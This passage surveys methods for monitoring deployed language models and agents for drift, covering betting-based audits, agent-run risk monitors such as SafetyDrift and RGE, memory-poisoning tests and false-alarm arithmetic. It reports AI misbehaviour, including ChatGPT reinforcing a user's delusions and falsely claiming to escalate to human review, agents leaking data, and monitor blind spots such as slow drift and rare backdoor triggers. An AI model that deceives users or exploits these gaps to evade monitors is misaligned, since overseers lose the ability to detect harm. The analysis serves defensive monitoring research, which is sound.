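A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass all nine outputs.

Smaller rises take longer to detect. With the best $\lambda$ for a small rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm of wealth grows by about $\delta^2/2 per output, so wealth reaches 20 after about $2\ln 20/\delta^2$, or $6/\delta^2$, outputs. For a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, that is roughly 100 outputs, similar to the 99 that a single planned test needs for 80% power. In practice, the gambler has to learn the best $\lambda$ from earlier scores, which adds to the delay.

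A long quiet period before a drift delays detection more. While nothing has changed, a monitor that keeps making that bet loses wealth about as fast as a real drift would later restore it. After 1,000 unchanged outputs, it takes roughly 1,000 drifted ones to return to its starting wealth of 1. A CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee on false alarms. A betting monitor can bet less while it is losing, or start new bets at intervals and divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among them.

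### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales need only a set of reference scores, whereas the bet above requires the true reference mean. For each new score, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If the new score is the fifth highest of 500, the p-value is about 0.01.

The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines this to mean that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint distribution. The p-values are then independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets against that even spread, with what *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes as a starting capital of 1. Any rule for the multiplier is allowed if it averages 1 over evenly spread p-values, a constraint that *Betting on Moments* (2026) uses to rule out average gains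 under exchangeability. One such rule is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise wealth from 1 to 25, which triggers the alarm.

The alarm line of 20 is stricter than necessary if monitoring will end soon. For a simple betting rule, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates by simulation that a line of 11.2 gives a 5% false alarm rate over 200 observations. With no end date, the estimated line is 18.7. These lower lines speed up detection, but they are estimates for one betting rule, whereas Ville's inequality guarantees that a line of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for every betting rule.

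### An auditing test for models behind an API

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of bet into an audit that requires only the ability to query a model. A regulator might use it to check that a deployed model still behaves like the version it certified. The test works as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current one.
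2. Score both answers between 0 and 1 with a behavior function, such as a toxicity classifier, giving $b$ and $b'$.
3. Pass the scores through a small neural network $\phi$ and multiply wealth by $\dfrac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$.
4. Raise an alarm if wealth has reached $1/\alpha$.
5. Otherwise, retrain $\phi$ on all the scores so far to make its next bets more profitable, and repeat.

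The network learns which scores have become more or less common, so the test can detect a change in the shape of the distribution even if the mean stays the same. The network trains on scores only after betting on them, so it never bets on a score it has already seen.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how much change the auditor will accept, with $\epsilon = 0$ allowing none. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest average difference, $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$, that any network $\phi$ of the chosen type could produce. If that difference is at most $\epsilon$, the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

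A distance of 0.004 means little by itself, so the team set the tolerance by measuring a change that an auditor would consider harmless. Changing only the sampling settings of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as temperature, produced a distance of 0.0038. But the estimated distance depends on how much training data the network has, and for some fine-tuned versions it kept rising until the team had used every available prompt. An auditor should therefore estimate the tolerance with the same batch size and number of prompts that the test will use.

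### What the audit detected

For the strict test with $\epsilon = 0$, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 unsafe answers, saving 10 checkpoints of each. They gave the models prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection and scored the answers with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the audit of the Llama model detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Detecting more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts, often a few hundred.

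To measure false alarms, the team compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. The team also compared each of the 10 Llama checkpoints with itself 24 times and got 2 false alarms in 240 tests.

They also repeated an ordinary 5% KS test after every 25 prompts. Over 4,000 prompts, it gave false alarms in 4 of 72 runs, compared with 1 for the betting test. The difference is surprisingly small given 160 checks per run. Both sets of answers came from the same prompts, so their scores were probably correlated, which makes a KS test less likely to raise an alarm. With independent samples, the KS test would probably have given many more false alarms.

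In the more realistic tolerance test, the team fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and question rewriting, and mean toxicity rose in every case. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even an "uncensored" model included for comparison. At a tolerance of 0.0038 and with up to 4,000 prompts, the audit detected all five versions in every one of 24 tests. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original.

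Above that distance, an alarm counts as false. For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised a false alarm at two of the tolerance settings. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. The estimated distance may also have been slightly too low.

Two translation audits show how much the result depends on the tolerance. In both, the team measured how much a Llama model's output changed when the prompt included a few worked examples, and used that amount as the tolerance. They then compared Llama with Aya, a multilingual model.

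| Mean translation score (BLEU) | Llama, plain prompt | Llama, with examples | Aya | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models (8 billion parameters each) | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.297 | Alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts |
| Larger models (70 and 35 billion parameters) | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.123 | No alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

For the larger models, worked examples had improved Llama's translations about as much as switching to Aya did, so the test counted the switch as acceptable. An auditor who sets the tolerance using a large "harmless" change will miss harmful changes of the same size.

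Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a rare trigger activates. If the provider might withdraw the baseline version, the auditor has to collect and store its answers beforehand.

### A model that changed under the same name

Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

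The ChatGPT-5 reversal that Kaplan cites is more recent and concerns safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) retested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, OpenAI's name for whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. Another language model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar topics. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones by about 10 to 1. In early October, on the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar factor.

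An older model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved about the same in both months, so a change in the simulated user or the grader probably didn't cause the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain because each test had only 14 conversations. People also graded the October conversations, but not the August ones, and found helpful behaviors ahead by only about 2.6 to 1.

This change was an improvement, but anyone still relying on the August test two months later would have misjudged the model. A regular betting audit could have detected the change with few conversations. In Richter's test, one pair of answers can at most double the bettor's wealth, so an alarm takes at least five pairs. If each conversation counts as one observation, 14 pairs could be enough to detect a change this large, provided the auditor fixes a simple bet in advance instead of training a network on so little data.

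### When the baseline is an estimate

Ville's inequality holds only if $\mu_0$ is the true mean of unchanged scores. Leong simulated streams of 500 unchanged scores to see what happens when $\mu_0$ is an estimate.

| Reference mean | False alarm rate per stream |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0 to 0.8% |
| Estimated from 2,000 scores | 0.2 to 2.2% |
| Estimated from 500 scores | 1.0 to 4.5% |

The ranges cover four safety classifiers. All the rates are below the 5% target, partly because the streams were short. As with a CUSUM, a reference mean that is too low makes unchanged scores look like drift. With 500 reference scores, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.045 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, the $6/\delta^2$ rule implies that a well-chosen bet would raise a false alarm after about 3,000 outputs. To monitor for longer, an operator needs a much larger reference sample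 or has to set $\mu_0$ somewhat above the estimate, which makes small rises harder to detect.

Leong withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the betting test was better than KS at detecting low mixing rates. The betting test had used the mean of 500 reference scores, while KS had only 100 scores and missed most streams at a 30% mixing rate. With the same 500 scores, KS missed none and took 72 prompts on average, compared with 123 for the betting test.

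KS was also faster on abrupt, complete changes when both methods had the same reference data, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The best reason to use a betting test is therefore its guarantee on false alarms, which has no time limit if the assumptions hold. Leong set the KS limit using streams of at most 500 prompts, so its false alarm rate would rise in a longer stream.

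### Starting a new bet at every output

A conformal bet loses wealth in quiet periods, so Leong's scan martingale starts a new bet at every output and keeps the latest 50. Because any of the 50 can set off the alarm, each has to reach a wealth of $50/0.05 = 1{,}000$, instead of the 20 a single bet would need. The monitor compares each new score with 500 fixed reference scores to get a p-value $p$, then multiplies each bet's wealth by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$. A score outside the range of the reference scores multiplies wealth by about 14, so three such scores in a row trigger an alarm.

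With the same settings for all four classifiers, the scan martingale gave false alarms in 0 to 1% of unchanged streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor, whose limits were set separately. But the scan martingale's unchanged streams were redrawn from the 500 reference scores, so they never contained a value outside that set. The argument for a 5% false-alarm limit covers only 50 outputs, and there is no proof for long streams. The argument also assumes that reusing a fixed reference set causes no problems, but if the set happens to contain too few high scores, every later p-value is slightly too small.

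The low false alarm rate also came with less power to detect changes on the two large classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The table shows the share of streams in which each method detected a change that grew to the stated mixing rate over 50 prompts.

| Mixing rate | Llama Guard, scan | Llama Guard, KS | ShieldGemma, scan | ShieldGemma, KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 73% | 7% | 67% |
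| 20% | 13% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

These classifiers give ordinary prompts a wide range of scores, so a changed score is less likely to look extreme. On DeBERTa, whose scores for ordinary prompts lie close together, the scan martingale did somewhat better than KS in one experiment and worse in another.

### Why dependent traffic breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that, without a change, past scores don't help predict the next one. Xie lists reasons why this assumption fails for deployed language models: users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed their results back into the model, and the sources the model searches change. After a high score in a heated conversation, another high score is more likely than usual, so a gambler who raises the bet at that point can make money even though the traffic as a whole hasn't changed.

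Suppose all the outputs in a conversation get about the same score. In one conversation in 100, their p-values will all be about 0.01 or lower. Under the square-root rule above, two such outputs raise wealth from 1 to more than 20. If the outputs were independent, only about one consecutive pair in 10,000 would have two p-values that low.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured a similar effect in time-series forecasting. Their monitor applied a conformal test martingale to forecast errors. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to calculate their errors. In simulations with no change, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. When the monitor used only every 96th forecast, the guarantee held again. On real data, the martingale raised an alarm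 in all 180 runs, and similar spacing made alarms much rarer.

The forecasts didn't involve language models, but an operator could easily create the same overlap by betting on a rolling average of harm scores. Each average shares most of its outputs with the one before it, so each bet should use a separate batch of outputs.

An auditor who controls the prompts can avoid most of the dependence between scores by drawing prompts at random and sending each one in a new session. For live traffic, Leong recommends sampling from independent sessions, though this doesn't make the scores exchangeable if users' topics change over time. Keeping one randomly chosen output from each conversation removes the dependence within conversations, but it discards most of the data and can't reveal a conversation that becomes more harmful from one turn to the next.

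## Following a single conversation or agent run

Sampling one output per conversation can't detect harm that exists only in the sequence of outputs. An agent may read a customer file, summarize it and email the summary outside the company. A chatbot may reinforce a false belief a little more each day. To catch either, a monitor has to follow a single conversation or run from the beginning and raise an alarm before it ends.

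### Why one run is harder than a population

A single run supplies few observations. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that an average over a conversation's last $W$ turns could detect. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a check with a 5% false alarm rate has 80% power only if the drop is at least

$$\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the drop must be at least 24 percentage points to be detected. A monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100, and splits the 5% across those 67 checks, needs a drop of 38 points. Averaging 18 conversations at the same turn lowers this to 9 points, but the alarm no longer shows which conversation changed.

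Turns also depend on one another. If the correlation between scores is 0.5 for neighboring turns and halves with each additional turn between them, 100 turns give about as much information about the average score as 33 independent turns.

A run may have no normal period to serve as a reference. In Şenol's bookkeeping tasks, accuracy began to fall almost at once. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a more general limit. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, a monitor that uses only the record must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a verified answer or a person's check.

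Ordinary changes of task can look like drift. A user may ask an agent to fix a bug and then to write to a client, which changes the agent's tools, data and vocabulary all at once. Such switches mostly average out across thousands of runs, but within one run each looks like a sudden change.

Monitors for single runs therefore rely on information from outside the run. Some learn from earlier runs what tends to precede harm, and others compare the run with the task the user assigned.

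### SafetyDrift: estimating the chance of a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, learn from earlier runs. After each step, their method records three things about the agent:

- **Data exposure:** the most sensitive data it has read so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
- **Tool power:** the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network).
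- **Reversibility:** whether its latest action can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool power can only rise, since an agent that has read a password has been exposed to it for the rest of the run. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading sensitive data makes a run mild, and reading credentials makes it elevated. A run counts as violated if the agent has read sensitive data, has used the network and then takes an irreversible action.

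The method treats movement between levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, so a run that enters it never leaves. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances from counts over 2,375 steps in 285 training runs. The table merges the elevated and critical levels because each leads to a violation on the next step 7% of the time.

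| Current level | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated or critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elevated or critical | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent at mild risk has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. To find the chance within two steps, add the chance of violating at once, the chance of staying mild and then violating, and the chance of moving up and then violating:

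$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 = 0.235.$$

Repeating the calculation gives a 45% chance of a violation within five steps. In general, if $P$ is the matrix in the table, the chance within $h$ steps is the last entry in the agent's row of $P^h$.

The chance of a violation within five steps is only $1 - 0.93^5 = 30\%$ from the elevated or critical level, so mild risk appears more dangerous than critical risk. This happens because the matrix combines different kinds of task. Mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in every kind of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate matrix to each kind of task. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps is 85% from mild and 97% from elevated. In data handling it is 56% to 67% from any level, and in system administration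 and debugging it is below 5%.

When the agent proposes an action, the monitor updates the three records, looks up the chance of a violation for that category and intervenes if the chance exceeds a limit. It might block the action, warn the agent or ask a person. The lookup takes less than 0.01 milliseconds, whereas a call to a judge model takes about 600 milliseconds.

The experiment used Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which produced 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps. The test set had 72 runs, of which 38 ended in a violation.

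| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Judge model, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift raised alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving the judge the latest actions as added context helped it catch slightly more violations, but it also flagged more safe runs.

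### How much the Markov chain adds

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent would eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, but this result follows from how they define the state and is weak evidence about how agents behave. In their fitted chain, the risk level never falls, and every level has some chance of leading to a violation. If that chance were even 1% per step, 63% of runs would reach a violation within 100 steps, and nearly all would given enough time. In the experiment, 186 of the 357 runs reached one. They caution that the result applies to agents working indefinitely, while real agents finish their tasks and stop.

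The comparison with the judge is also uneven, because the rules that update the monitor's state also decide whether a test run counts as a violation. The judge was asked only whether an action was a safety violation, so it could disagree with the rules and still be right. The rules depend on which tool an agent used but not on what it sent. An agent that removed all personal data from a summary before emailing it would still count as a violator. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, and some may have been harmless. By the published rules, an agent would also count as a violator if it looked something up online, later read a sensitive file and then permanently deleted something, even though no data had left the company.

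The task category alone predicts violations about as well as SafetyDrift does. Communication and data handling accounted for 180 of the 186 violating runs but only 20 of the 171 safe ones. Flagging every run in those two categories before the agent did anything would have caught 96.8% of violations and flagged 11.7% of safe runs. SafetyDrift, which receives the category as an input, caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs on the test set. Its four false alarms match the number of safe data-handling runs expected in a test set of that size, so it may have flagged all of them. A version of the monitor that also used the previous state gave identical results.

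The chain could still be useful for timing, because it lets a risky task proceed until the agent has read something sensitive. To show that it improves detection, researchers would need to test it within one category, on tasks that only sometimes end in a violation.

### Comparing a run with the task

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compare a run with what the user authorized. An agent that has to fix one setting may go on to review the entire configuration, using appropriate tools at every step. Their monitor, RGE, scores departures from the task in three respects:

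- **Role:** whether the agent stays within the scope the user gave it.
- **Goal:** whether it still pursues the same objective.
- **Evidence:** whether its claims and decisions rest on what the user supplied or what it has observed.

Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what would show that each part is complete. At every step, a language model fills in a fixed form covering what the agent intends, whether that fits its role, which requirement the step might complete, and whether the agent is still working after everything is done. Fixed formulas convert the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, combine them over time and determine whether to intervene. An auditor can therefore replay the calculation and see which deviation set off an alarm, though the language model may still have misread a step. The method needs about one model call per step, which takes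 far more computation than SafetyDrift's table lookup.

He and colleagues first tested nine measures that score each step separately, such as the model's uncertainty about its next words. The best reached a ROC-AUC of 73% on test runs in which attackers used only ordinary system tools. Scoring completed runs for role, goal and evidence raised this to 97–99%. The 73% is for single steps, so some of the gain may come from reading the whole run rather than from the three scores.

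The test runs for the online monitor used desktop tasks, financial documents and hospital records. With the two largest language models tested, the F1 score for detecting drift was above 93% on all three types of run, and "benign coverage" was at least 95.8%. If that term means the share of benign runs the monitor did not flag, it gave false alarms on at most about 4% of them.

These results share a weakness with SafetyDrift's. Each drifting run copied a benign one up to a marked step and then departed from the authorized role, goal or evidence, so the test contained the kinds of drift that RGE measures. The monitor did worse on runs with no such marked departure, such as those where an agent kept working after the task was complete. In those runs, detection depended on whether completion was visible from outside.

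*Drift No More* (2026) also scores how closely agents keep to their task, their role and the current state of the work. This alignment score averaged 0.81 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones, and 87% of failures came within two turns after it fell below 0.55. An operator would also need to know how often a low score was not followed by a failure, since each of those cases would be a false alarm.

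### Finding the memory responsible

When an agent's stored memories cause the drift, the operator has to find out which one to remove. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the DART team) test each memory by restoring a recorded run to the moment before an action, rewriting that memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction, and letting the agent continue. They also continue the run with the memory unchanged, using the same random seed. Comparing the two shows whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a violation or let the agent complete its task.

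In one example, an airline-booking agent had retrieved five memories. One was harmless despite its suspicious wording, while another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the memory with the address kept the user's credentials from leaking. A filter that judged each memory by its text could easily have removed the wrong one.

The experiments are too slow for a live service. A run of 20 actions with five memories available at each one requires 100 replays, and the team repeats them to reduce the effect of chance. It therefore runs the replays in advance and trains a model to predict the four outcomes from what is known before an action. In live use, DriftGuard flags a memory if any of the four predicted risks exceeds a limit.

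The method is designed for planted or misleading memories. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, however, agents became less safe after collecting many harmless lessons about completing tasks. If several lessons push an agent in the same direction, removing one may change nothing, so testing them one at a time could make each one look harmless even though together they cause the drift.

### OpenAI's switch to monitoring whole runs

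OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company adopted this kind of monitoring. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI observed unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had not revealed and paused access. Many of the usual safeguards checked individual actions, so they could miss a sequence of acceptable steps with an unacceptable result.

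Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the entire run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The results are hard to compare with those of other monitors because OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, and a replayed run doesn't always take the same course as the original. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, the company reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards. It had deliberately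 made the first version cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt users less.

### Fast and slow averages of a conversation

A conversation usually has no task description to compare it with, so some monitors use its own earlier turns as the reference. *HoloAegis* does this with its fast and slow moving averages of embeddings. After each turn, it scales both averages to length 1 and computes

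$$D_t = 1 - s_{\text{fast}} \cdot s_{\text{slow}}.$$

This is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An alarm sounds when $D_t$ passes a limit.

Suppose the newest turn has a weight of 0.5 in the fast average and 0.1 in the slow one. If a user switches to an unrelated topic, 90 degrees from the old one, $D_t$ jumps to 0.22 on the next turn and reaches about 0.5 two turns later, then falls as the slow average catches up. If the conversation shifts by 2 degrees every turn, it also moves 90 degrees within 45 turns, but $D_t$ levels off at about 0.04 and never reaches an alarm threshold of 0.2. The method is therefore most sensitive to abrupt changes, including harmless ones.

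The paper tested the method on 496 conversations, using a small classifier trained on the results to detect attacks spread over several turns. The ROC-AUC was 73.0% with both averages, 68.4% with a single average and 65.6% with only the last turn. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averaging methods overlap widely (65% to 81% and 61% to 78%), so the gain from the second average could be due to chance.

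Comparing a conversation with fixed examples avoids the problem of a moving reference. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) does this for long coding sessions, in which an assistant may gradually stop following standing instructions such as "always verify before claiming success". It compares prompts with examples of proper work and of known failures. The choice of examples affected accuracy more than the choice of embedding model or how the scores were combined.

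### What the first two turns reveal

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether the path of a conversation through embedding space gives early warning of an attack. They generated 7,525 conversations in which one language model gradually escalated its requests to get a harmful answer from another. They trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones, using features such as the length of the path and how early unusual turns occurred.

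With full conversations, the ROC-AUC was 99%, but nearly all of that came from conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after an average of 3.3 turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, the ROC-AUC fell to between 65% and 70%.

| Turns available | Path features | Llama Guard 4 |
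|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 57% |
| 5 | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 63% | not reported |
| 2 | 61% | not reported |

So two turns contain some information about how an attack will end. Llama Guard did no better than chance with four turns, probably because the openly harmful text tends to come later.

A signal this weak would produce many false alarms. With all six turns, the best classifier caught 68% of successful attacks, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. Since 21.9% of these attacks succeeded, it must have flagged about 40% of the failed ones. Requiring six turns also excluded about 88% of the successful attacks, because they had ended sooner. All the conversations were attacks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag an ordinary user.

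### CUSUM rules on 100-turn dialogues

Şenol tested a CUSUM on single bookkeeping dialogues of 100 turns. A program gave the model a correct summary of the accounts at every turn to remove the early collapse in accuracy. The questions became harder at set points in 18 dialogues per model and stayed at the same difficulty in 12 others. Şenol chose the rules using GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM detected a change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

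The monitor failed partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. A later version without this delay caught the change in 14 of 18 Llama dialogues and 15 of 18 Gemma dialogues. But it also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama dialogues, and Şenol designed it after seeing the first results.

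Both versions measured accuracy against an answer key, which a live service wouldn't have. Logical coherence can be measured without a key, and a simple threshold on it flagged 11 of the 18 changed dialogues in the first version and 16 in the second. It also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged ones, respectively.

Measures of quality can improve while a model is failing. In dialogues where GPT-4o-mini worked from the full conversation history, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell sharply. The model consistently based its answers on the same incorrect picture of the accounts, so an operator who relied on consistency to detect problems would have missed the failure.

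The experiment measured accuracy, not harm, and its models are well behind the current best, but a harm monitor would face the same shortage of data. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor for a single dialogue reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. The actual changes in accuracy were between 10 and 30 points.

### A million words with one user

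In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Their conversation ran to more than a million words over about three weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the full transcript and reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

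Here the classifiers that score individual messages did detect the problem. Adler said OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but their signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety system (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). ChatGPT also told Brooks several times that it had sent the conversation for human review, which it could not do. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress.

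A running count of flags might have been enough in such a case. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of ordinary replies and 30% of replies in a delusional spiral. A single flag means little, because an ordinary conversation of 100 replies would contain about five. An alarm that sounds at 13 flags in 100 replies would almost always catch the spiral and would go off in only about 1 in 700 ordinary conversations. In practice, false alarms would be more common because the classifier's mistakes tend to cluster in certain conversations.

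Counting works only if messages score high often enough. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, warns that signs of unhealthy dependence may accumulate across benign exchanges. A user might gradually give up other relationships without any one message looking alarming. *CompanionSafe* (2026) simulated conversations between companion characters and users with varied personalities, and found that safety risks rose over successive turns across ten language models.

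One way to catch such patterns is to have a judge read each message together with everything before it, as in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025). This can reveal a change that no single message shows, but it takes far more computation, because over 100 turns the judge reads 5,050 turns of text instead of 100. A conversation as long as Brooks's would have to be summarized or split.

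Following users for weeks also creates a privacy problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a monitor looking for these signs would also have to read the conversations of the other 99.93%. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that such monitoring could become surveillance, especially if companies keep the results as lasting profiles or use them to increase engagement.

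## What false alarms cost, and how the three approaches compare

A monitor for something rare will mostly raise false alarms. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a monitor that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would still raise 14 false alarms for each correct one. Every alarm takes someone's time, and too many can make a monitor useless. Singh describes alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore their monitoring or switch it off.

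### Why most alarms are wrong when drift is rare

Suppose a share $\pi$ of runs drift, and a monitor flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift monitor flagged 94.7% of violating agent runs and 11.8% of safe ones. More than half of the runs in their test ended in a violation, so 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were correct. If 1% of runs ended in a violation, 10,000 runs would include 100 violating ones, and the monitor would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 1,168 of the 9,900 safe runs, so only 7.5% of its alarms would be correct.

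| Share of runs that drift | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 53% (the test set) | 90% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

The test set had only 34 safe runs, so the false alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 27%. If 1% of runs drift, that range means between 3% and 16% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.96%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 310 safe runs with no false alarms.

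The keyword rule in the same experiment flagged a larger share of safe runs than of violating ones, so a run it flagged was less likely to be a violation than a run picked at random.

Real drift may be much rarer than 1%. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and none reached the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and many came from staff deliberately provoking misbehavior. The true rate could be higher if the monitor missed cases. But a monitor with SafetyDrift's false alarm rate would have raised more than a million false alarms on the same traffic.

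### Nothing changed, or nothing harmful changed

A false alarm can occur when an unchanged model happens to produce some high scores. The operator can make this kind of false alarm as rare as they like by using larger samples, stricter limits or a betting test that allows for repeated checks.

Other false alarms occur because something did change, but harmlessly. Users may have taken up a new topic, or a new version of the model may write longer answers. The data really do differ in these cases, so collecting more data makes an alarm more likely. If a new feature raises the scores of harmless outputs by a tenth of a standard deviation, a one-sided 5% test against a known mean raises an alarm 26% of the time with 100 outputs and 94% of the time with 1,000.

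An operator can measure the two kinds separately. Comparing a model with itself shows how much its outputs differ when nothing has changed. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something similar in their study of ChatGPT by repeating their questions. The same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, so a smaller difference between versions would have been little evidence of a change.

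The matched benign fine-tune described earlier is the best control for harmless change, but it works only for changes the operator makes on purpose. It can't control for changes in users, because the operator has no way to create a matched, harmless version of last month's users.

### Leong's test on mixed traffic

Leong measured how much ordinary variety in harmless traffic can inflate false alarms. The original reference came from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts for training safety classifiers. For the test, Leong combined harmless prompts from that collection with general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Leong then removed every prompt that the DeBERTa classifier scored above 0.5, which left 3,768 prompts, about half of them from WildGuardMix.

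The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this mixture. When Leong reset the alarm limit using a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

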